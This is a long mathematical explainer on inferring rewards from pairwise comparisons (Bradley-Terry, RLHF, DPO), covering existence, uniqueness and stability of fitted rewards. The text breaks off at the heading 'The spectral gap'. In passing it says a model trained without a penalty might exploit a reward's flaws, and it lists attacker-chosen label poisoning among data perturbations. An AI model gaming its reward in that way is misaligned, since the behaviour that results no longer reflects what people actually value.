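# Is inferring rewards from comparisons a stable problem? Preference learning as an inverse problem

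## What is the inverse problem, and what would make it well-posed?

Preference learning means estimating how much people value things from the choices they make between them. Someone picks the better item from each of several pairs, and a statistical procedure turns these choices into a score for each item. Statisticians have rated tournament players this way since the 1920s, and psychologists have used similar methods for about as long. AI developers took up the idea in the 2010s, and it is now a common step in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

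Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a calibrated number on either (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical record. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The only feedback recorded is that the person preferred the second answer. It doesn't show how much better that answer was, or whether the person cared about the right name or about the caution.

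A developer wants to infer a reward from such records, meaning a number for each response that represents how much people value it (economists usually call this utility). The developer can't observe the reward, so they infer it from people's choices, assuming that it influenced them. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, call the rule that turns an unknown quantity into measurements the forward mapping, and the task of recovering the unknown from the measurements the inverse problem. In an X-ray scanner, the unknown is the density of the patient's body at each point, the forward mapping is the physics of absorption along each beam, and the inverse problem is to reconstruct that density from the intensities at the detector. In preference learning, the unknown is the reward, the forward mapping is a model of how people choose, and the measurements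 are their choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, draw the same parallel for signal-processing engineers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of the field uses the same forward map. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Item A beats item B with probability

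P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two items with equal rewards split the choices evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the better item 73% of the choices, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Inverting the formula shows that if A wins with probability p, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Zeng and colleagues derive the S-shaped curve by assuming that a person perceives each item's reward plus a random error and picks the item with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, this gives exactly the formula above. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

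Suppose items A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Taking the log-odds of these percentages gives back the differences in reward, which are 1, 1 and 2. The differences determine the rewards only up to an added constant, since rewards of 12, 11 and 10 predict the same choices. Now suppose A beat C only 73% of the time. All three differences would be 1, but the difference between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, so no rewards could produce these percentages.

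In practice nobody has the percentages either. One has a finite list of winners and losers, and the usual procedure picks the reward under which that list is most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. It maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ ln σ(r(winner of comparison i) − r(loser of comparison i)).

A comparison contributes −0.007 to this sum if the winner leads by 5, and −5 if the winner trails by 5. Confident mistakes therefore weigh very heavily, so a wrong label can have a large effect.

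In a tournament, each player has one reward, but a language model can give far too many responses to score one at a time. Developers instead fit a reward function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. Liu and colleagues describe how developers replace the output layer of a trained language model with a layer that returns a single number. The network condenses each prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, 12,288 for GPT-3), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Because all responses share the same weights, a label on one pair also shifts the rewards of responses that nobody has compared.

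### What RLHF and DPO do with the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted reward as a training target. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers, then fit a reward to people's comparisons, and finally adjust the model so that its answers earn high rewards. This last step maximises the average reward minus a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began. Liu and colleagues explain that the fitted reward is imperfect, so without the penalty, the model might exploit the reward's flaws instead of improving.

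Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model π* gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π_ref is the starting model. The last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula contains only such differences. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and train the language model on the comparisons directly. DPO still solves an inverse problem with the same forward map. The unknown is now the language model itself, with the reward implicit in its probabilities.

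### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what a problem needs in order to be well-posed. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, state his conditions for inverse problems:

1. Existence: there is a solution for every possible set of data.
2. Uniqueness: there is only one.
3. Stability: the solution changes continuously with the data, so that as the error in the data shrinks to zero, the error in the solution does too.

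A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. In the three-item example, existence fails because the percentages are inconsistent, and uniqueness fails because the common level of the rewards is undetermined. Both failures have routine fixes. We can accept the best-fitting rewards instead of an exact fit, and we can set the common level by convention, for instance by making the rewards sum to zero.

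Failures of stability are harder to see, and the textbook example is differentiation. Suppose we want to find a car's speed from a record of its position over time. The forward map adds up speed over time to give position, so the inverse is the derivative. If the record contains a small ripple, δ sin(t/δ), the position is wrong by at most δ, but the speed is wrong by as much as 1, however small δ is. Melnyk and Neumayer work through an example of this kind. Reducing δ from a thousandth to a millionth makes the position record a thousand times more accurate but leaves the speed error at 1. A faster ripple of the same height can make the speed error arbitrarily large.

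Whether the problem is well-posed depends on how we measure error in the data. It becomes well-posed if two position records count as close only when their slopes are also close. But Melnyk and Neumayer point out that we have then, in effect, already measured the derivative, so there is nothing left to invert.

### The condition number

A problem can meet all three conditions and still be useless. A teaching note hosted by the University of Arkansas, *Example: Sensitivity of Linear Systems*, has a neat case with two unknowns:

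0.999 x₁ + x₂ = 1.9989
x₁ + 1.001 x₂ = 2.0010

The only solution is x₁ = 101.1, x₂ = −99. Rounding the right-hand sides to three decimals changes 1.9989 to 1.999 and leaves the other number unchanged, but the only solution is then x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. Each equation describes a line in the plane, and the two lines are almost parallel, so a tiny shift in one of them moves their crossing point far.

The condition number puts a figure on this. For a system Ax = b it is κ(A) = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix A can stretch a vector. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, proves the bound that gives the number its meaning. An error δb in the data produces an error δx = A⁻¹δb in the solution, so ‖δx‖ is at most ‖A⁻¹‖ · ‖δb‖. And since b = Ax, ‖b‖ is at most ‖A‖ · ‖x‖. Putting the two together,

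‖δx‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) · ‖δb‖/‖b‖.

A relative error in the data can grow by at most a factor of κ. For the two equations above, κ is about 4 million when vectors are measured by their largest entry. Going from the rounded data back to the unrounded changes the data by one part in 20,000 and the solution by a hundred times its own size. The error is therefore amplified by a factor of 2 million, about half the bound.

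### Ill-posed or only ill-conditioned

Those two equations are well-posed. Every right-hand side has exactly one solution, and halving the data error halves the error in the solution. Bednarski and Roith note that every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, so a system with finitely many unknowns and an invertible matrix always meets the third condition, though it can still be ill-conditioned. They also consider a finite version of differentiation. When the curve is sampled at N points, the inverse becomes a finite matrix, which is stable by definition but can multiply errors by more than N − 1. That is tolerable for ten points but not for a million, and the finer the grid, the closer the behaviour comes to the discontinuity of the original problem. Melnyk and Neumayer give this as the reason mathematicians study infinite-dimensional problems that no computer will ever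 handle, since the infinite case predicts how the finite versions deteriorate.

A condition number can also show how close a problem is to being ill-posed. Higham (2020) explains in *What Is a Condition Number?* that, for matrix inversion and several other tasks, a problem with condition number κ is a relative distance of 1/κ from the nearest singular problem, where the condition number is infinite. The example has a condition number of 4 million, so a strictly ill-posed problem lies one part in 4 million away. Moving each of the four coefficients by 0.00000025 in the right direction makes the two left-hand sides proportional, and the system then has no solution for most data and infinitely many for the rest.

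Finite problems can also be ill-posed. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (Leonov and Lukyanenko, 2026) gives the example of singular systems, where one chooses the smallest of many solutions. That choice varies continuously with the data when the coefficients are exact, but it can jump when they are uncertain. In the equation ax = 1, for example, every x fits equally badly when a = 0, so the smallest is 0, but the solution is a thousand when a = 0.001 and a million when a = 0.000001. This matters for comparisons because removing some of them changes which pairs the record covers, and so affects the problem's coefficients as well as its right-hand side.

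Authors disagree on the vocabulary. Li calls a very large condition number "asymptotic ill-posedness". *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) uses an ill-conditioned matrix as its example of a stability failure, and another Arkansas note, *Condition Numbers*, places all problems on one continuum, with ill-posed problems at the end where the condition number is infinite. The strict usage is still worth keeping because the two kinds of problem have different remedies. Good enough data will always solve a problem that is only ill-conditioned, though such data may be unattainable. A strictly ill-posed problem needs an added assumption about the answer, which regularization supplies, because better data alone is not enough.

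Reward inference over a finite set of items is mostly ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed. If the comparisons link all the items and the rewards' common level is fixed, rewards vary continuously with the choice probabilities as long as every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The third condition strictly fails when a probability reaches 0 or 1. If A always beats B, for example, the log-odds are infinite and no finite reward gap fits. The condition can also fail when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, such as a reward for every conceivable text with no restriction on how it varies between texts. A neural network has finitely many weights, so it is a finite version of that unrestricted function, roughly as the N-point grid is a finite version of the curve.

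### What "stable" has to specify

Comparison data can go wrong, or simply come out differently, in at least six ways:

- Sampling noise: the same people, answering the same questions again, would not give all the same answers. If the true gap between two items is 1, a hundred comparisons of the pair estimate it with a standard error of about 0.23, and ten thousand with about 0.023.
- Dropped comparisons: somebody filters the dataset, or never collected certain pairs.
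- Flips: a misclick or a misreading reverses the recorded winner. If A has won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, one flip moves the estimated gap by 0.05.
- Other annotators: people with different values, or with more or less patience, label the same pairs.
- Poisoning: an attacker chooses which comparisons to flip or add.
- A wrong model of choice: the labels are accurate, but people do not choose according to the Bradley-Terry curve.

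These perturbations affect different parts of the problem. A flip changes only a recorded answer, whereas a wrong model of choice puts the error in the forward map, where careful labelling cannot remove it. An inferred reward that barely changes under one perturbation may change a great deal under another, so a claim of stability is meaningful only if it specifies the perturbation.

It also needs a measure of change, because the same change can be large by one measure and small by another. If an item's reward rises enough to increase its lead over a rival from 5 to 7, the reward has changed a lot, but the item's predicted chance of winning has only gone from 99.3% to 99.9%. If two items' rewards differ by 0.01 and the lower one rises by 0.02, the rewards and probabilities barely change, but the ranking reverses. Researchers track whichever quantity suits their purpose. *Strong Preferences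 Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), for instance, uses predicted probabilities, and its "M-sensitivity" identifies cases where a small change in one choice probability changes another by more than M times as much.

Leonov and Lukyanenko define worst-case accuracy as the largest error that any data within a distance δ of the truth can cause, and the condition number also describes the worst case. The two equations show how much worse this can be than other cases. Raising both right-hand sides by 0.0001 moves the solution from (1, 1) by 0.1, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount moves it by 200. With two unknowns, a random error has an even chance of falling in the bad direction. With thousands of unknowns and a single bad direction, only a small part of a random error of the same overall size falls in that direction, while an adversary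 can put the whole error there. Statistical guarantees for preference learning mostly concern random error. Pukdee and colleagues, for example, bound the error from having a finite random sample, and find that it depends on the margins between the compared responses and on how well the comparisons connect them. Such a bound does not cover labels that somebody picked for their effect.

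## Does a best-fitting reward exist, and is it the only one?

A fitted reward can be stable only if the comparisons determine one. Maximum likelihood doesn't always give a single best-fitting reward. For some sets of comparisons, no best fit exists because every reward can be improved on. For others, infinitely many rewards tie for the best fit.

### Rewards that run to infinity

Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and choose A every time. If A's reward is higher by d, the Bradley-Terry model gives this record a probability of σ(d)¹⁰. This probability is 28% for a gap of 2, 93.5% for a gap of 5 and 99.95% for a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best, and the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist. If A loses one of the ten comparisons, the estimate exists and is ln 9, or about 2.2.

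A group of items can cause the same problem. Suppose A and B each beat the other sometimes, and so do C and D, but A and B win every comparison with C or D. Raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount leaves predictions within each pair unchanged and improves every prediction between the pairs, so the likelihood keeps rising.

In 1957, L. R. Ford found the necessary and sufficient condition for a finite, unique maximum-likelihood estimate to exist. "Unique" here means unique once some convention has fixed the rewards' common level. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022), which also credits Zermelo's 1929 paper, states the condition that however we split the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison,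 the resulting graph must be strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) summarises Ford's result in this form.

Ford's condition guarantees that the best fit lies at finite rewards. If the rewards spread out without limit, the gap between some higher group of items and the lower group must also grow without limit. Under the condition, some item in the lower group has beaten one in the higher group, and the log-likelihood of that result falls roughly as fast as the gap grows. Spreading the rewards far enough therefore always makes the fit worse. The best fit is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward, because the log-likelihood curves downwards in every other direction.

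The gap between the two groups can depend heavily on a few upsets. If the lower group has won only one comparison against the higher group, deleting that label sends the gap to infinity.

Nobody can check Ford's condition until the results are in, but one can estimate the chances beforehand. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler requirement that implies Ford's: the comparisons link all the items, and in every compared pair each item has won at least once. With n items and at least L comparisons of each compared pair, the probability of missing this requirement is at most

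n(n − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))ᴸ,

where κ is e raised to the difference between the highest and lowest true reward. For ten items whose rewards span a range of 2, the bound is about 16% with 50 comparisons per pair and 0.03% with 100. Ford's condition itself can hold with far less. Three comparisons are enough for three items if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### One judgement per pair

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. In the data they cite, Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, so Ford's condition is unlikely to be a problem there. When developers train a reward model, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with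 N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues report that estimating N separate scores theoretically requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

The graph of wins then consists of N/2 separate pairs, each joined by a single arrow, and Ford's condition fails in every pair. With 100,000 comparisons of 200,000 responses, a developer who gave each response its own score would get an infinite score gap within each of the 100,000 pairs and could not compare scores between pairs.

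Developers avoid this by having all responses share the same weights. With a reward of the form r = w · φ, where φ is a response's list of features, a comparison depends only on the feature difference z = φ(winner) − φ(loser). Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on these differences. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a counterpart to Ford's condition for this regression, taken from 1984 work by Albert and Anderson. Suppose some choice of weights gives the winner at least as high a reward as the loser in every comparison and a strictly higher one in at least one, which statisticians call separation. Doubling such weights always improves the fit, so the estimate runs to infinity and again there is no best fit.

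Separation is easy to get when there are many features. LLaMA 7B has 4,096, so it can fit any 4,096 comparisons perfectly, whatever the labels, by solving the equations w · zᵢ = 1, provided that the feature differences are linearly independent. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, separation is impossible, because no weights can put both answers ahead. But if each pair has only one label, the data contain no direct contradictions. If developers train the whole network, not just the last layer, they can probably separate much larger datasets.

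*ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes using response times as extra evidence of how strongly people prefer one answer, makes the same point about single labels. Fitting them without regularization could in theory push reward differences towards infinity. In practice the differences stay finite, partly because neural networks tend to give similar items similar rewards. The size of a fitted gap therefore partly reflects the network and the training procedure, including when training stopped. DPO has the same difficulty with unanimous labels. A penalty on large rewards gives even the 10-of-10 record a finite gap, as shown in the section on regularization.

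### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when a finite best fit exists, it isn't unique, because adding the same constant to every reward fits the comparisons equally well. A constraint is needed to choose one solution. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), one can require any weighted sum of the rewards to equal zero, as long as the weights don't sum to zero. For example, one can set a single item's reward to zero. Requiring two items to have equal rewards wouldn't work, because they would stay equal whatever constant was added to every reward.

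One constraint is enough only if the comparisons link all the items. If nobody has compared any item in one group with any item in another, each group has its own free constant. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) expresses this in terms of "strengths", which are e raised to the reward. Doubling every strength in one group, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to every reward in it, doesn't change the likelihood. No number of additional comparisons within the groups changes this.

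Language-model data usually has this gap by design, because annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward preserves every Bradley-Terry probability. So if an answer about South African politics has a reward of 3 and a poem has a reward of 1, people wouldn't necessarily value the answer more. *ResponseRank* describes a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code. The fitted function will still assign numbers to both, but the data gives no basis for comparing them.

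Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. It doesn't affect the exact solution of the RLHF objective, because rescaling the probabilities separately for each prompt cancels c(x). But if a developer keeps only answers with a reward above 2, that threshold is stricter for some prompts than for others, and the data can't show by how much.

Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing link. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in having annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. In the full version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), they find that comparing answers to different prompts significantly improves reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt are similar.

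Shared features create a further ambiguity. Suppose that a reward depends on an answer's length, its politeness and whether it contains code. If, in every compared pair, either both answers contain code or neither does, the comparisons don't constrain the weight on code. More generally, if a direction v satisfies v · zᵢ = 0 for every comparison i, adding any multiple of v to the weights doesn't change the predictions for the compared pairs. Ordinary gradient training leaves the weight on code at its starting value, because each update is a combination of the observed feature differences and has no component along v. That starting value then affects the rewards when the model has to choose between an answer with code and one without.

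Pukdee and colleagues use a measure called "connectivity", which falls to zero when the comparisons never vary along a direction in which the test answers differ. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Their bound on the error of the fitted reward is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the bound gives no guarantee when connectivity is zero. If the comparisons vary a little along that direction, the problem is merely ill-conditioned.

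The unit of reward is also partly a convention. The Bradley-Terry model sets it by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) drops that assumption and learns a noise level for each response along with its reward. Multiplying all the rewards and noise levels by the same positive number then leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper proposes also collecting data on how likely each response is to clear each of two fixed quality thresholds. Together, these two likelihoods determine both the reward and the noise level.

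### Why noisy choices carry more information

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask which changes to a reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data. They study agents that earn a reward at each step. People compare stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, by their return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve with a known level of noise.

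Skalse and colleagues prove that if people can compare stretches of any length, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. Even the common shift is determined, because the allowed comparisons include a single step against an empty stretch, which has a return of zero.

If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the reward is less certain. We can then choose a number Φ(s) for each state s, with the same value k for all starting states, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount per step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a robot's halfway point and zero elsewhere. The robot now earns 9 extra for reaching the halfway point and loses 10 for leaving it on the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. In general, the return of every complete trajectory changes by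 the same amount, −k, so people's comparisons stay the same. The data therefore determine how good each complete trajectory is relative to the others, but not how the reward is divided among its steps.

These results change if people never make mistakes. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Someone who always picks the better outcome would make the same choices if the rewards were 10, 2 and 0. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, so multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the choices. In some tasks, many other order-preserving changes to the rewards don't either. With Bradley-Terry noise, how often people pick the worse option depends on how close the two options are, which makes the two sets of rewards easy to tell apart. The best outcome would beat the second-best 73% of the time with the first set and 99.97% of the time with the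 second.

The difference matters when an agent has to take risks. Suppose it can have the middle outcome for certain or gamble on an even chance of the best and the worst. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0, it should take the certain outcome, because the gamble is worth only 1.5 on average, but with rewards of 10, 2 and 0 it should gamble, because the average rises to 5. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that noiseless comparisons are one of the few data sources they study that can fail to determine the best behaviour, even in a fixed environment.

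They warn that their results rely "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on infinite data. If people's error rates follow some other curve, the inferred order may still be right, but the inferred magnitudes will be wrong. When each pair has only one label, we can't observe the error rate for any pair, so information about magnitudes has to come from pooling similar pairs or from the network itself.

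A simulation in *ResponseRank* suggests that the network itself adds much of the information about the size of reward differences. In each of 100 runs, a small network learned from 50 comparisons of items with 20 random attributes. The fitted reward differences had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true ones, both when the simulated annotators made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model and when they made none. Without mistakes, the labels contained only order, so the network's tendency to fit smooth functions must have supplied much of the information about size. This tendency helps if the true reward is also smooth, as it was in the simulation, where another neural network generated it.

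### Data that no reward can fit

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists. Now suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and annotators compare each pair 100 times. To match these percentages, each of the three reward differences would have to equal the log-odds, ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. They would then add up to 2.54, but reward differences around a loop must add up to zero, so no reward predicts all three percentages.

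The wins form a loop through all three items, so Ford's condition holds and there is a unique best fit. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an item's reward is the number of comparisons the item won minus the number the model predicts it would win, so the two must be equal at the maximum. Each item won 70 comparisons against one opponent and 30 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. Equal rewards also predict 100 wins for each item, so they are the best fit.

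A developer who looked only at the rewards would conclude that people are indifferent between A, B and C, even though they have a clear preference in every pair. Collecting a million comparisons of each pair would give the same answer. Such cycles could arise from attention, if people notice different features in different pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate attention from reward.

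Pukdee and colleagues describe what the fit does in general. Suppose people choose the first item of a pair with probability p and the model predicts q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. They prove that, apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry training loss is proportional to the average of this divergence over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, fitting therefore amounts to a projection: it selects the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to people's real ones, and "closest" depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

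If people do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the weights don't matter in the long run, because the right reward brings the divergence to zero for every pair at once. Otherwise, the fit must accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and it gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often. The table shows how much this can matter for the cycle by giving the best-fitting rewards when annotators compare all pairs equally often, and when they compare one pair ten times as often as each of the others.

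| Pair compared ten times as often | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| C and A | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three items can rank first. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, close to the true 70%. But it predicts that B beats C only 41% of the time, so it reverses people's preference for B over C, and it also reverses their preference for C over A.

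Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items. They took choice probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry model and altered them so that no reward could reproduce them but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted reward fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 with the original probabilities, and from about 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points with the original probabilities but was still 6.6 points with the altered ones. A fitted reward can therefore converge as data accumulate while its predictions remain wrong, so convergence alone is weak evidence that the model is right. Refitting with different weights on the pairs would be a better check, since with plenty of data a correct model should give nearly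 the same reward each time.

How the developer builds the pairs also affects whether a reward can fit them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some reward fits the preferences exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two sources. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. They suggest being suspicious of datasets that strongly violate this independence, such as those where someone wrote each preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

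The mix of pairs can also change unintentionally. Suppose we add an exact copy of B to the cycle and again compare all pairs equally often. A is now compared with two options it usually beats, and C with two that usually beat it. The best fit changes from three equal rewards to about 0.2 for A, 0 for B and its copy, and −0.2 for C.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method, even with regularization, can be sensitive to near-copies in this way. To demonstrate this with text, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. At first, descriptions about romance received the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates of some descriptions, descriptions about art did, although the simulated annotators' tastes had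 not changed. They designed the example to show the effect, and say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Near-copies then share the weight one answer would get, and in the Paris experiment the average rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same. But this only settles which weighting to use. Preferences like the A, B, C cycle have no true reward, so no weighting can recover one.

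## How does the choice of which pairs to compare affect stability?

The mix of pairs matters when no reward fits people's choices, as in the cycle of A, B and C, but it also matters when people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In that case, the right reward is the same whichever pairs annotators compare, but one wrong label can change many estimated rewards by a lot or only two by a little, depending on the set of pairs.

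### How the rewards respond to a changed label

At the best fit, each item has won exactly as many comparisons as the model predicts. Suppose the data change a little, so that item i's wins change by Δsᵢ. The rewards then have to shift until the predicted wins match again. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of p(1 − p) where its height is p. So if i's lead over j grows slightly, i's predicted wins against j grow by that amount times mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), where mᵢⱼ is the number of times annotators compared the two and pᵢⱼ is i's predicted chance of winning. Adding up over all opponents gives

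Δsᵢ ≈ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)(Δrᵢ − Δrⱼ).

There is one such equation for each item. If we collect the coefficients in a matrix H, the equations become Δs ≈ H Δr, and so

Δr ≈ H⁻¹ Δs.

When the data change, the rewards move by H⁻¹Δs, where H is the curvature matrix (the second derivatives of the training loss) and Δs is the change in the gradient of the log-likelihood. The same formula holds for any smooth model fitted by maximum likelihood. The less the loss curves, the further a given change in the data moves the solution.

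For the Bradley-Terry model, the entry of H for a pair of items is −m·p(1 − p), and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero, so H is a weighted graph Laplacian. The rows sum to zero because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any prediction. H therefore has no ordinary inverse, and H⁻¹ means the inverse of H restricted to rewards that sum to zero.

Suppose two groups of items have many comparisons inside each group but only one pair linking them. If annotators compared that pair ten times and each item won five, the link has a weight of 10 × ¼ = 2.5. Flipping one of those ten results changes the estimated reward difference between the two linked items by about 1/2.5 = 0.4. No other comparison links the groups, so every item in one group shifts by the same amount relative to every item in the other. The exact shift is ln(6/4) ≈ 0.405, because the record goes from 5–5 to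 6–4.

Now suppose annotators compared every pair among ten evenly matched items ten times. Flipping one result between A and B changes the difference in their rewards by 8/(10 × 10) = 0.08. A's reward rises by 0.04, B's falls by 0.04 and the other eight stay the same. The wrong label shifts the difference a fifth as much as before because A and B have each also been compared with the eight other items, and those comparisons constrain their rewards.

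Dropping a comparison has a smaller effect than flipping it. If A won, dropping the result removes one actual win and p predicted wins, where p is the model's probability that A wins. The gradient therefore changes by 1 − p, whereas flipping the result changes it by 1. Dropping one comparison of the linking pair shifts the two groups relative to each other by about 0.2.

The formula is a linear approximation, and it fails when the change is large relative to the data. If annotators compared the linking pair just twice and each item won once, flipping one result should change the fitted gap by 2 according to the formula. But one item would then have won both comparisons, so the fitted gap would be infinite.

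### Comparisons as resistors

The equations above also describe an electrical circuit in which each comparison is a resistor between the two items compared. Its resistance is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for evenly matched items. If one unit of current enters at A and leaves at B, the voltage at each item equals the change in its reward when one result flips in A's favour. The voltage difference between A and B is the effective resistance between them.

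Ten comparisons of the same evenly matched pair are ten resistors side by side, with a combined resistance of 0.4. Resistances along a chain add up, so if A and B have each met C ten times but never each other, the effective resistance between A and B is 0.8. (A near-certain result makes p(1 − p) small and the resistance large, which the next section takes up.)

Han and colleagues use two standard facts about such circuits. First, the largest voltage difference in the circuit is between the points where the current enters and leaves. So to first order, flipping a pair's label changes any reward difference by at most that pair's effective resistance. Second, adding a resistor never raises the effective resistance between any two points. Extra comparisons therefore never make the measurement of a pair worse, though they may not improve it.

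Which extra comparisons help depends on where the circuit is weak. Suppose each of the two groups above has five items, and every pair inside a group has been compared ten times. Another hundred comparisons inside the groups would leave the 0.4 unchanged, but ten between a second pair of items, one from each group, would open another route for the current and cut it to 0.26.

Effective resistance also measures sampling noise. If the labels are independent and follow the model, the variance of an estimated reward difference is approximately the effective resistance of the pair, and the standard error is its square root. This is why, in the earlier example with a hundred comparisons and a gap of 1, flipping one label moved the estimated gap by only 0.05, while the standard error was 0.23.

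The table applies these rules to ten evenly matched items and a fixed budget of 450 comparisons, spread equally over the compared pairs.

| Which pairs annotators compare | Comparisons per pair | Largest effect of one flip | Standard error for the worst-measured pair | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 10 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 25 |
| One item with each of the others (star) | 50 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 12.5 |
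| Neighbours around a ring | 45 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| All pairs within two groups of five, plus one link | about 21 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Neighbours along a chain | 50 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.2 |

Foster's theorem on resistor networks explains why the third column is the same in four of the five rows. For n evenly matched items and N comparisons, the effect of a flip on its own pair, averaged over all the comparisons, is 4(n − 1)/N, which here is 36/450 = 0.08. This average doesn't depend on which pairs a developer chooses to compare. The choice only determines how evenly the effect is shared among the labels and how far it spreads. In the chain, a flip in the middle moves 25 of the 45 reward differences by 0.08. With all pairs compared, a flip moves one difference by 0.08 and sixteen by 0.04, and doesn't change the other 28.

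### The spectral gap

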